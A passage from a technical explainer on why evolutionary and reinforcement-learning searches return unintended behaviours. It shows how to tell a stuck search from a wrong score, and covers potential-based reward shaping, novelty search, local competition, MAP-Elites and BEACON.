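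A standard epidemic model illustrates the problem. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average time a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data therefore determine this difference but not the two values separately.

For example, β = 0.4 per day with D = 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. So does β = 0.3 with D = 10, because 0.3 − 0.1 is also 0.2. Both fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The pair their program returned depended on its starting value of D.

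They found a similar problem in real medical data. They built 1,000 models to predict the pressure inside a person's eye, partly from genetic variants, and each model used a different selection of variants. Many variants often occur together, so a model can use one in place of another with little effect on its accuracy. The models performed about equally well on British people similar to those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so picking the model with the best British score would have been a poor way to find one that worked well for the other group.

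D'Amour and colleagues studied larger neural networks by combining repeated training runs with further tests. They trained 50 image-recognition models identically except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The models' accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points. But they report substantial ambiguity in how such models perform on images unlike those used in training.

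A designer can apply the same procedure to walking robots or evolved programs. The designer repeats the search, keeps the candidates with nearly equal scores, and tests them under conditions that the score did not cover, such as a push, a slippery floor or a different body weight. D'Amour and colleagues also check whether results on the new test follow the small differences in the original score. If they do, the candidates were not equal, and the tolerance was too wide. If they don't, the original score can't identify the candidate that will cope best, and the designer should use the new test to choose. A few runs will not reveal every behaviour, so close agreement between them is weaker evidence than a clear difference.

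Comparing runs can also help locate a fault. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where the wrong solution fits the data better. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped it predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse, and repeated training would tend to produce the same flaw. Krčah's second height measure had a similar fault, because it gave the upturned poles a higher score than real jumpers. If some runs have a flaw and others with equal scores don't, the designer may only need an extra test to choose between them. If every run has it, the flaw may raise the score, or the search may have settled on an easy behaviour and missed a better one, as probably happened when Popov's robot arm flipped the brick.

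## Telling a stuck search from a wrong measure

When a search for walkers keeps returning creatures that fall over, walking may still score higher, but the search stopped before finding it. A longer or wider search can fix that. Or falling may really score higher, in which case the search worked correctly and the designer wrote the wrong measure. More searching will then only find creatures that fall in higher-scoring ways.

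### Why a search stops at a local optimum

Suppose a single gene, x, determines how a creature moves. The scores below are invented, and they change linearly between the listed points.

| x | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Falls over | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | Barely moves | 0.1 |
| 1.8 | Walks clumsily | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | Walks well | 0.8 |

A population of fallers is at x = 1.0. A mutation to 1.1 lowers the score to 0.4, and a mutation to 1.3 lowers it to 0.2. The nearest candidate that scores higher than falling is just past 1.8, about 0.8 away. No smaller step towards walking raises the score, so a program that keeps only its highest scorers discards the creatures that could have been the parents of walkers.

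The population can still escape if one mutation jumps across the whole valley. Many programs use Gaussian mutation, which adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The chance of a long enough jump depends heavily on the curve's standard deviation. The last column of the next table assumes that each generation has 240 offspring, as in Sims's runs, and that all their parents are exactly at the falling peak.

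| Standard deviation | Chance that one mutation beats falling | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 in 10¹⁶ | about 7 trillion generations |
| 0.2 | 3 in 100,000 | about 130 generations |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | about 1 generation |

At the speed of Sims's computer, the wait in the top row would be more than 20 million years.

Large mutations can make further improvement less likely, though. If the walking peak is symmetrical, about 48 per cent of mutations with a standard deviation of 0.1 improve a candidate at x = 2.0, but only 25 per cent of those with a standard deviation of 0.3 do. Real creatures also have many genes. If walking needed two genes to make this jump at the same moment, the chance at a standard deviation of 0.3 would fall from 0.4 per cent to about 1 in 70,000, and with three genes it would be about 1 in 18 million.

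A reinforcement learning program that follows the slope of the score has the same problem. If it starts at x = 1.3, it climbs back to falling, but if it starts at 1.5, it climbs to walking. The starting point alone can therefore determine which behaviour a run ends with.

A population can hold fallers and early walkers at once, but selection quickly removes this variety. With 60 survivors in a population of 300, each survivor fills five places in the next generation on average, including its own. Suppose one creature scores higher than all the others, its descendants inherit its score, every survivor has the same number of offspring, and there is no mating. The creature's line then grows from 1 to 5, 25 and 125. At the next selection it takes all 60 surviving places, so all 300 creatures in the following generation descend from it.

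Harmful mutations would slow this takeover, while Sims's rule that faster creatures had more offspring would speed it up. The 300 descendants would differ only by a few generations of mostly small mutations. An early walker at x = 1.5, with a score of 0.2, would probably have disappeared by then, although its descendants could have climbed the slope to 0.8 given more time.

### Deceptive scores and half-built skills

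The two-peak score is deceptive for a creature at x = 1.2 because the creature raises its score by moving towards 1.0, away from the best solution. A robot scored on its closeness to a maze's exit can meet the same problem in a dead end. Deception depends on the search as well as the score, since a program with mutations of standard deviation 0.3 would easily cross this valley.

A coarse score makes deception more likely because partly developed skills don't raise it. Walking needs legs that can carry the body, balance, and joints that push in the right order. A creature that swings its legs in a good rhythm but can't balance may topple after one step and travel less far than a tall, rigid column. The distance score doesn't measure rhythm, so the program removes the creature and keeps the column.

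Withholding credit for partial progress can make a search much slower. Suppose walking requires three changes, and each appears in 1 per cent of offspring. If the changes must come in order and the score rises after each one, the search needs about 100 offspring per change, or 300 in all. If the score rises only when all three are present and partial versions do not survive, the changes must appear together, which takes about a million offspring.

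A flat score gives the search no direction, whereas a deceptive score steadily leads it away from the goal. Popov's reward was flat because the robot arm received it only for finished stacks. With more exploration, the arm may eventually finish a stack by luck.

The problem is less obvious when creatures' bodies and controllers evolve together. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues studied this in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures* (2016), using soft robots made of small cubes in a 7 × 7 × 7 grid. Each cube could be empty, passive tissue or muscle, and each muscle swelled and shrank rhythmically, with its own timing. One network described the body and another the timing, so a mutation could change either network without changing the other. The score was the distance travelled in one direction over 20 muscle cycles. As in Sims's work, the robots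 first settled on the ground, to discourage falling.

Across 30 runs of 5,000 generations, the final body appeared at generation 558 on average and the final controller at generation 2,926. Cheney and colleagues then froze the bodies and let only the controllers evolve further. Freezing the bodies at generation 25 or later did not significantly lower the final score, whereas freezing the controllers at generation 100 did. The smallest p-value for these body freezes was 0.06, so later body changes may have brought a modest benefit that 30 runs were too few to detect.

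The early bodies were not the best possible. Different runs ended with different bodies, and among the ten best runs, only the top two had changed their bodies after generation 1,000. Cheney and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake this kind of early settling for healthy diversity, and they cite earlier work by some of their own team as an example. Likewise, if a designer repeats a search and finds a different gait each time, the runs may have found equally good solutions, or each may have stopped at a different local optimum.

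Cheney and colleagues propose that changing the body disrupts control because a controller tuned to the old body sends the same signals to the new one, where they produce different movements. The new body might be better after 50 generations of retuning, but the program scores it immediately and usually discards it. Changing the controller is less disruptive because the body still responds to signals in the same way.

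Cheney and colleagues' evidence comes from one kind of robot. Soft bodies may be so adaptable that almost any shape can move over flat ground, although the pattern persisted when they added a penalty for energy use that favoured more specialised shapes. It disappeared when they allowed muscles only two possible timings. The final bodies then appeared at generation 665 on average and the final controllers at 795, not a significant difference. With only two timings, however, choosing a muscle's timing is much like choosing its material, so body and controller are hard to separate. They also report early signs that evolution works better if each new body has time to adapt its controller before the program scores it.

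### The cheetah that ran on its back

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards in a vertical plane, and its reward is its velocity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a training run in which the robot learned to travel on its back.

Irpan's "best guess" is that the robot first learned through random movements that falling forward earned more reward than standing still. In his account, it then learned that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was flipping consistently, learning to move on its back was easier than learning to stand up and run.

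Reinforcement learning can lose variety in this way even with a single agent, because the agent's training data come from its own behaviour. An agent that nearly always falls forward collects few examples of anything else. Irpan describes a similar failure in a two-segment arm that was supposed to reach a target. Its random starting weights produced extreme forces that spun the arm very fast, and it would have needed several well-chosen actions in a row to stop.

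In Irpan's experience, poor local optima were much more common than behaviours that earned more reward than the intended one. He gave no count, and he was judging the algorithms of 2018. Stronger algorithms escape some of the local optima that stopped earlier ones, so the proportions may have changed.

### Scoring the intended behaviour

Watching a strange behaviour is often not enough to identify its cause. In *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated humanoid flailed its arms as it ran, which the paper calls a "probable local optimum". It may be one, but flailing could also help the humanoid balance at speed. Comparing the scores for running with and without flailing would be better evidence.

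To tell a stuck search from a wrong measure, the designer can build or demonstrate the intended behaviour and score it with the same program the search used, under the same conditions. If it scores higher than the behaviour the search found, the search is stuck, because it missed a better candidate. If it scores lower, the measure is wrong, because it ranks the unwanted behaviour above the intended one. If the scores are equal, the measure doesn't distinguish between the two behaviours.

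Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) describes almost the same procedure, which he calls the "Optimization Verification test". His example is a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The recogniser gives each possible sentence a score and searches for the one with the highest. To find the fault, the engineer scores the correct sentence too. If it scores higher than the wrong one, the search failed to find it; otherwise, the scoring needs work.

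Ng also applies the test to a helicopter that must land with its engine off. The test compares the program's landing with a human pilot's, which must be better but need not be perfect. If the pilot's landing earns the higher reward, the learning algorithm is at fault. Otherwise, the reward is at fault. Ng counts a tie as a fault in the reward, since a correct measure should score the better landing higher. But with a coarse objective, a tie is a fault only if the designer wants only one of the behaviours.

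His lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, add a check on the simulator. If a controller flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter, the simulator is probably at fault, and the engineer should deal with that before comparing scores. Virtual creatures have no real counterpart to test, so their designer has to correct the suspected fault in the simulator and rerun the candidate.

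For the falling column, the answer depends on the heights involved. A 10-metre column scores 0.5 metres per second in a ten-second test. If a designer builds a walker that averages 0.8, the search that returned the column was stuck. But any column taller than 16 metres would beat that walker, and a 20-metre column would score 1.0. The designer should therefore also compare the walker with the tallest column the rules allow. If that column scores higher, improving the search would probably lead to taller columns, and the measure needs repair even though the walker beat the column the search found.

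A static 1-metre tower easily outscores Krčah's jumper under his first height measure, so the measure is wrong, and no improvement in the search would put that jumper ahead. Krčah's other runs had already produced jumpers, so he did not have to build one by hand for this comparison. Under his second measure the jumper beats the tower but loses to the upturned pole, so a designer has to repeat the test whenever the search returns a new kind of behaviour.

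One behaviour can show both a stuck search and a wrong measure. Judging by the published rewards, Popov's robot arm would have earned far more by stacking the bricks than by flipping one, so the search was stuck on the whole task. On the smaller task of picking up a brick, flipping and lifting earned the same reward because the faulty height measure could not distinguish them.

If chance affects the scores, the designer needs repeated trials to recognise a tie. Suppose a creature's speed varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. If the designer tests two such creatures 25 times each, the difference between their average speeds has a standard error of about 0.03. A gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, but a gap of 0.2 is very unlikely to be.

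### When the test gives a poor answer

The main difficulty is that the designer may be unable to build the intended behaviour. People often use a search precisely because they can't write a controller by hand. There are a few partial substitutes:

- **Another search.** A designer can train a walker with a more prescriptive score, perhaps one that specifies the gait, and then measure it with the original score.
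- **A demonstration.** Ng's human pilot plays this part. It works only if a person can control the same machine, or one very like it.
- **A drawn movement.** An animator can draw the path of each body part, and the program can score the drawing. This tests the measuring rule but not whether any creature could produce the movement. A high score for an impossible walk does not show that the search is stuck.

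The reference must also be a design the search is allowed to produce. If the rules allow six blocks and the hand-built walker has ten, its high score is no evidence that the search missed anything. The designer may need to raise the block limit.

A clumsy reference causes a different mistake. Suppose a hand-built walker averages 0.3 metres per second, the falling column found by the search averages 0.5, and a skilled walker would average 0.8. The test correctly shows that the measure ranks the hand-built walker below the column, but it would be wrong to conclude that falling is the best behaviour under this measure. The measure is deceptive because it ranks clumsy walking below falling, even though skilled walking scores highest.

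A win for the reference is therefore stronger evidence than a loss. If the reference is a legal candidate and wins, the search missed something better. After a loss, the designer should try to improve the reference, or estimate how high a good version could score, before rewriting the measure.

### Reward shaping

If the highest-scoring behaviour is the intended one but is hard for the search to find, a designer can add rewards for progress, as Popov and colleagues did, but these rewards can create new problems. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

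Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a bicycle on a short track with four positions and a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for every move between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward move, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains a point from every round trip, so without a time limit it can earn more by going back and forth than by finishing.

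The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the original *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent progress towards the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. On Klassen's track, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still gains 3 points, but a backward move now loses 3. A round trip therefore costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

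The theorem holds because the added rewards cancel. Over a run of T steps from s₀ to s_T, their discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, so if the final potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did. Every policy's expected return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policies remain the best. As Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

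The condition on the final potential matters in a timed test because runs end in different places. A reward for each change in position has the form of F, with position as the potential and γ equal to 1, but adding it can change which policy is best. To satisfy the theorem, the program would have to subtract the final position at the end, which would cancel the reward for travelling. The theorem also compares policies from the same starting state, so in a search that changes the body as well, the designer would have to give every starting pose the same potential.

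Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them by a positive number, may alter the best policy in some environment. A different bonus may still be harmless, but it lacks this general guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

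Potential-based rewards therefore cannot repair a wrong measure. If flipping a brick and lifting it earn the same return, they will still tie after the designer adds any such reward, and if flipping earns 10 points more, it will stay 10 points ahead. The designer has to change what the original reward measures, for instance by checking which face of the brick is on top.

These rewards can change how learning proceeds. Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting with estimates based on the potential. In effect, the designer supplies a first guess that experience can still correct.

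A good guess can save a lot of exploration. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crossed a square grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It lost 1 point per step, and each step went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the remaining penalty by dividing the number of squares left by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential, so a position 12 squares from the goal had a potential of −15. They report that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time. The benefit may be smaller in harder tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only a marginal gain in learning speed for a humanoid robot, although the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping rewards.

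The cancellation also limits which stuck searches this method can help. A learner that uses the reward from each step gets useful information earlier. But an evolutionary program such as Sims's uses only each candidate's total, and if the starting potentials are equal, every total changes by the same amount. The same fifth of the population would survive, and the fallers would still displace the early walkers. To help such a population, the designer has to change the ranking or select survivors by something other than their score.

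## Searching for new behaviours to leave a local optimum

In the two-peak example, selection by score removed the early walkers because they didn't travel as far as the fallers. Novelty search can keep such candidates because it chooses parents only by how new their behaviour is. Later methods combine novelty with the score, or compare scores only among similar candidates.

### Novelty search step by step

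The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, such as a robot's final position, and a distance measure. The program also keeps an archive, a permanent record of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The procedure of Lehman and Stanley then repeats these steps:

1. Run each new candidate and work out its descriptor.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. The average distance to them is the candidate's novelty.
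3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a fixed threshold.
4. Stop if the candidate has reached the goal.
5. Otherwise, let the most novel candidates reproduce, with mutations.

If d₁ to dₖ are the distances from candidate x to its k nearest neighbours, its novelty is

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.

For example, suppose the archive holds the end points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), k is 2, and there are no other candidates to compare. A robot that ends at (1, 1) is about 1.4 units from (0, 0) and 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its novelty is 1.0. A robot that ends at (5, 5) is √(4² + 5²) ≈ 6.4 units from each of the same two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 6.4.

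The second robot is more likely to reproduce, even if the goal is at (1, 2). Scoring robots by their closeness to that goal would have favoured the first robot, which is 1 unit away, over the second, which is 5 units away.

A behaviour becomes less novel as robots repeat it. If the program stores (5, 5), the next robot to end there is at distance 0 from one stored point and 6.4 from the next nearest, so its novelty is only 3.2. If the program stores that endpoint too, a third robot ending there scores 0. The archive also makes the population less likely to drift back to places it has left.

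Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in their experiments, which would give these two robots 1 and 41 instead of 1.0 and 6.4. Squaring gives more weight to the furthest of the k neighbours, so it can change which candidate ranks higher.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search with no goal need not wander forever, because many different controllers produce the same behaviour, and walls and the laws of physics limit which behaviours are possible. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways. Once the search has found them, a robot has to stay up for longer to do anything new.

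Their search also tends to find simple behaviours first, because it uses NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds parts to them.

### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley first tested novelty search on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the search scored robots by how close they finished to the goal, another by the novelty of their final positions, and a third at random. The versions were otherwise the same, and each run could use up to 250,000 trials.

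Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. In the hard maze, a robot also had to pass through areas that scored much lower to reach the goal.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty | Solved by closeness to goal | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tested |

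On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, about a third of the 56,334 that the closeness score needed. On the hard maze it took 35,109 trials when it succeeded. The closeness score did no better there than random scores, so it gave the search no useful guidance. (The paper elsewhere gives its number of successes as four, which makes no difference to this comparison.)

Removing two walls from the maze almost eliminated the advantage of searching for new behaviours. A robot could now leave the maze and finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the route to the goal. Scoring robots by their closeness to the goal did not solve the problem either. The search for new behaviours succeeded five times and the search using the closeness score succeeded twice, a difference that was not significant.

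Lehman and Stanley also varied the descriptor in the enclosed hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, for a descriptor of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. When the program recorded only which of 16 squares the robot finished in, the search still solved the maze but took 117,107 trials on average.

Using closeness to the goal as the descriptor worked much less well, with 11 successes in 40 runs. This descriptor doesn't distinguish between two robots at the same distance from the goal, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the right route.

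The two-peak example has the same problem. In a ten-second test on a straight track, the good fallers travel 5 metres and the worst of their mutants only 1 metre, so the population soon includes fallers that travel every distance in between. An early walker that travels 2 metres therefore doesn't count as new if the descriptor records only final position. Recording the position every second would distinguish the walker from the fallers, because a falling column travels its full distance in a few seconds and then lies still.

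Lehman and Stanley used this kind of descriptor to evolve walking. Their simulated robot had two legs and no torso, and its controller could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Each test lasted 15 seconds or until the robot fell. Over 50 runs with each method, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected by distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best one selected by distance travelled 6.8 metres.

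About 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a repeating gait, whereas more than 40 per cent of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search results also varied more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for the distance runs, so a designer who does only one run may get a poor result.

Some of the benefit of searching for novelty may have come from extra information. The novelty descriptor contained up to 30 numbers about where the robot was and when, while the score contained only the distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that the score could not have used this information without favouring a particular style of walking.

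In *Solving deceptive tasks in robot body-brain co-evolution by searching for behavioral novelty*, Krčah (2010) tested novelty search on robots whose bodies and controllers evolved together. It did significantly better than selection by score when the robots had to get around a barrier, a deceptive task, but had no advantage in swimming. Krčah attributes the lack of advantage to the large, unconstrained space of swimming behaviours. Open water probably has the same effect as the missing maze walls, because a swimmer can reach a new place by turning slightly.

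### Competing only with similar creatures

Each of Sims's runs tended to settle on one kind of creature. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, tried to evolve many kinds in a single run, using Krčah's version of Sims's system. Their descriptor consisted of the body's height, mass and number of active joints. The objective was the distance a creature travelled.

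Local competition scores a creature by counting how many of the 15 creatures with the most similar bodies travelled less far than it did. For example, a tall, light creature that travels 2 metres and beats 12 of its 15 neighbours would score 12, while a medium-sized one that travels 20 metres but beats only five of its neighbours would score 5.

The program combines this count with novelty without weighting them. It ranks one creature above another only if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If a creature is more novel but less competitive than another, neither outranks the other.

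Lehman and Stanley compared four versions of the search, running each 15 times with a population of 1,000 for 500 generations. All four versions also favoured creatures whose genetic descriptions had an unusual number of parts, so that new body parts had time to become useful.

| What the search rewarded | Fittest creature | Variety of bodies | Performance across body types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | Middle | Lowest | Lower |
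| Novelty of body alone | Least fit | Joint highest | Lower |
| Novelty, and distance compared with all creatures | Fittest | Middle | Lower |
| Novelty, and distance compared with similar creatures | Middle | Joint highest | Highest |

For the last column, they divided the possible bodies into bins. In each bin, they compared the distance of a run's best creature, on a logarithmic scale, with the best from any run, and then averaged the results. The measure therefore shows how fully a run exploited the body types on average, not how many it found.

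Selecting only for novel bodies produced a wide range of creatures that could not move effectively, which is unsurprising because height and mass are poor predictors of whether a creature can walk. Comparing the distance each creature travelled with that of all the others produced the fittest individual, but those runs generally converged on one body plan. A typical run with local competition kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures at the same time.

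Local competition might have helped with Sims's falling creatures. In a ten-second test, a 1-metre creature that walks clumsily at 0.1 metres per second loses to a 10-metre column, which averages 0.5 by falling over. But the walker beats fallers of its own height, which average 0.05, so with local competition it could survive long enough to improve. The tall column would survive too, and the designer would have to choose between them at the end.

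### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simpler way to keep good candidates of many kinds. The user chooses a few features and divides each one into intervals, which together form a grid. The program stores at most one candidate, the "elite", in each cell. The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Create a set of random candidates, test them, and record the score and features of each.
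2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the one with the highest score.
3. Choose a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant, or combine it with another elite.
4. Test the new candidate and find the cell that matches its features.
5. Store the new candidate if the cell is empty or the current occupant has a lower score. Otherwise, discard it.
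6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the whole grid.

Suppose a designer sorts robots by height and mass, with ten intervals for each, making 100 cells. The program alters a tall, heavy robot that moves at 0.9 metres per second and gets a shorter, lighter one that moves at 0.3. If the best robot already in the new robot's cell moves at 0.2, the new robot replaces it. The new robot doesn't have to beat the one it came from, because they are in different cells.

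This prevents one creature's descendants from taking over the whole population. Every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, whatever its occupant's score. If 50 cells are filled and one contains an early walker, that walker will produce about five of the next 240 offspring. The walker can lose its place only to a better candidate in the same cell.

Novelty search with local competition has to measure the distances between creatures in every generation, and what counts as new keeps changing. MAP-Elites only has to look up one cell. Mouret and Clune argue that this also makes it easier to predict where the search will concentrate.

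"Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites" tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The algorithm sorted the networks into a grid by total connection cost and by modularity, the extent to which a network divides into separate groups. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than ordinary evolution, novelty search with local competition or random sampling.

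MAP-Elites also found the best single network, even though ordinary evolution searched only for that. Mouret and Clune think this is because the task is deceptive. They traced the ancestors of four elites and found that the family lines often crossed several regions of the grid, so a network that was good in one region could lead to a better one elsewhere. They call the paper a preliminary draft and warn that its data may change, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

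The grid grows quickly as the designer adds features. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. A run of 200,000 trials, the length Bendib and colleagues used, would leave at least 800,000 of those million cells empty. Some cells will stay empty however long the search runs, because no possible robot has that combination of features.

### Adding novelty when progress stops

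A search can also start with the score and turn to novelty only when it gets stuck. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built on the method of Salimans and colleagues, which shifts a neural network's weights towards the altered copies that did best. In the new versions, the influence of each copy depends on

w × score + (1 − w) × novelty.

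The program first converts scores and novelty values to ranks, so their units don't matter. The weight w ranges from 0, where only novelty counts, to 1, where only the score counts. Conti and colleagues tested both extremes, an equal mixture, and an adaptive version in which w starts at 1, falls when the score stops improving, and rises when improvement resumes.

In one task, a simulated humanoid earned reward for the distance it walked in one direction, but walking straight ahead led it into a small three-sided enclosure that acted as a trap. The descriptor was the humanoid's final position.

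The score-only search got stuck in the trap in all ten runs. Novelty alone avoided it but made slow progress in the rewarded direction. The equal mixture did better than either. The adaptive version did best. It walked into the trap at first, then got out as the weight on novelty increased.

On open ground with no trap, where walking in any direction was rewarded, the score-only search finished ahead of both novelty alone and the equal mixture. The adaptive version did about as well as the score-only search. Searching for novelty alone still consistently produced walking.

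The results on 12 Atari games were similar. Novelty alone had a lower median score than the score-only search in nine games. The adaptive version did better than the score-only search in eight games, worse in two and the same in two. Each method was run five times per game.

One of the ties was *Seaquest*, in which the player shoots targets underwater and has to surface for air. The score-only search settled at 960 points with a player that dived to the bottom and never came up. Surfacing loses points for a while but lets the player earn far more later. The equal mixture learned to surface and reached about 2,330 points.

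The adaptive version stayed at 960 because it adapted too slowly. It changed w by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so after 200 generations w could have fallen no further than 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let w change every ten generations, the adaptive version did as well as the equal mixture. A designer who uses this method has to decide how long to wait before trying something new.

Unlike the score-only search, the novelty versions also trained several networks at once and gave more training to the most novel ones. The trap task used five networks, and when some got stuck, the search rewarded the others for exploring elsewhere. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they had not separated the effect of training several networks from the effect of novelty itself.

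*Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (Segal and Sipper, 2022) applies a similar idea to a population. The algorithm chooses some parents for their scores and others for their novelty. The share chosen for novelty rises by a tenth of the population after a generation with no improvement and falls by the same amount after an improvement.

They tested this on a maze in which the agent had to back away from the exit to get around an obstacle. Novelty search could find the exit but struggled to find faster ways of reaching it, because a second agent that finishes in the same place doesn't count as new. The combined method could switch back to the score and refine the solution. On the version of the maze that rewarded only a quick escape, the combined method kept improving slightly after novelty search had begun to level off.

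### When every trial is expensive

Running tens of thousands of trials is practical in a fast simulator but not in a chemistry laboratory. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024; since revised) describes a form of novelty search for cases where so many trials are impractical. The program fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the outcome of an untested candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

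For each new trial, the program draws one function at random from those that fit the data and uses it to predict every candidate's outcome. It then tests the candidate whose predicted outcome has the greatest average distance from its k nearest earlier outcomes. Because the function is drawn at random, a candidate with an uncertain outcome will sometimes look very novel and get a trial. The program calculates these distances using the model's estimates of earlier outcomes rather than the raw measurements, so a measurement error is less likely to pass for a new behaviour.

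Tang and colleagues tested BEACON on a deceptive maze in which a controller with eight adjustable numbers had to guide a ball to a goal. BEACON was the only method that solved the maze in all 20 repetitions. The other methods included older forms of novelty search and one that used a similar statistical model to search for high reward.

The methods generally started with 20 random trials and then chose another 80 to 300. This is far fewer than the 35,109 that novelty search needed in the 2011 hard-maze experiments, but the mazes and controllers were different, so the gap does not measure how much the method has improved.

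BEACON also searched databases of up to 98,000 metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals that can store or separate gases. In all three tasks, it found materials in every range of gas uptake that the researchers defined. In an artificial problem where many outcomes were rare, it reached nearly 80 per cent of the outcome regions, while the other methods stayed below about 40 per cent.

Most of these experiments measure variety, which is what BEACON is designed to find. They don't show that it would find the best material for a particular use. Tang and colleagues also offer a version of BEACON that lets the user exclude uninteresting or well-studied outcomes.

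Pure novelty search also does not favour the better of two candidates with identical descriptors, although Liu and colleagues noted that their performance can differ substantially.

### Should a search drop its objective?

Lehman and Stanley conclude more broadly from their experiments that pursuing a goal directly can prevent a search from reaching it. They compare the problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person first has to push inwards, which looks like the wrong direction.

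In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that a score rewards candidates for being close to the goal, but the early steps towards a difficult goal may look nothing like it. A search that follows the score will discard those steps. The designer could reward them if they were known in advance, but they are harder to identify when the goal is more ambitious. Lehman and Stanley conclude that the score becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. Novelty search keeps anything sufficiently new, so it can keep useful steps even when nobody knows they are useful.

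The maze results fit this argument. Searching by the closeness score was slower than searching for novelty on the medium maze and nearly useless on the hard one. Another example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. When researchers made some of those pictures the target, the same algorithm that had produced them could not find them again. However, matching one exact picture is an unusually narrow goal, whereas a designer of walking robots would accept many different gaits.

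One reply is that novelty search also fails when there are too many ways to be new, as in the open maze and with Krčah's swimmers. Mouret and Clune say that it generally works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. A descriptor with many features can still work, as one of 400 numbers did in the enclosed maze. The problem seems to arise when a candidate can keep doing new things without learning anything useful. The maze walls prevented this, but many ambitious goals may have no equivalent constraint.

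Critics can also object that the choice of descriptor reintroduces the designer's aims. In the maze, the goal was a location, and the descriptor recorded the robot's final location. For the humanoid, Conti and colleagues acknowledge that seeking new positions also tends to encourage walking. When the descriptor recorded only body shape, the search produced creatures that could not move. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that the choice of features strongly biases which creatures evolve.

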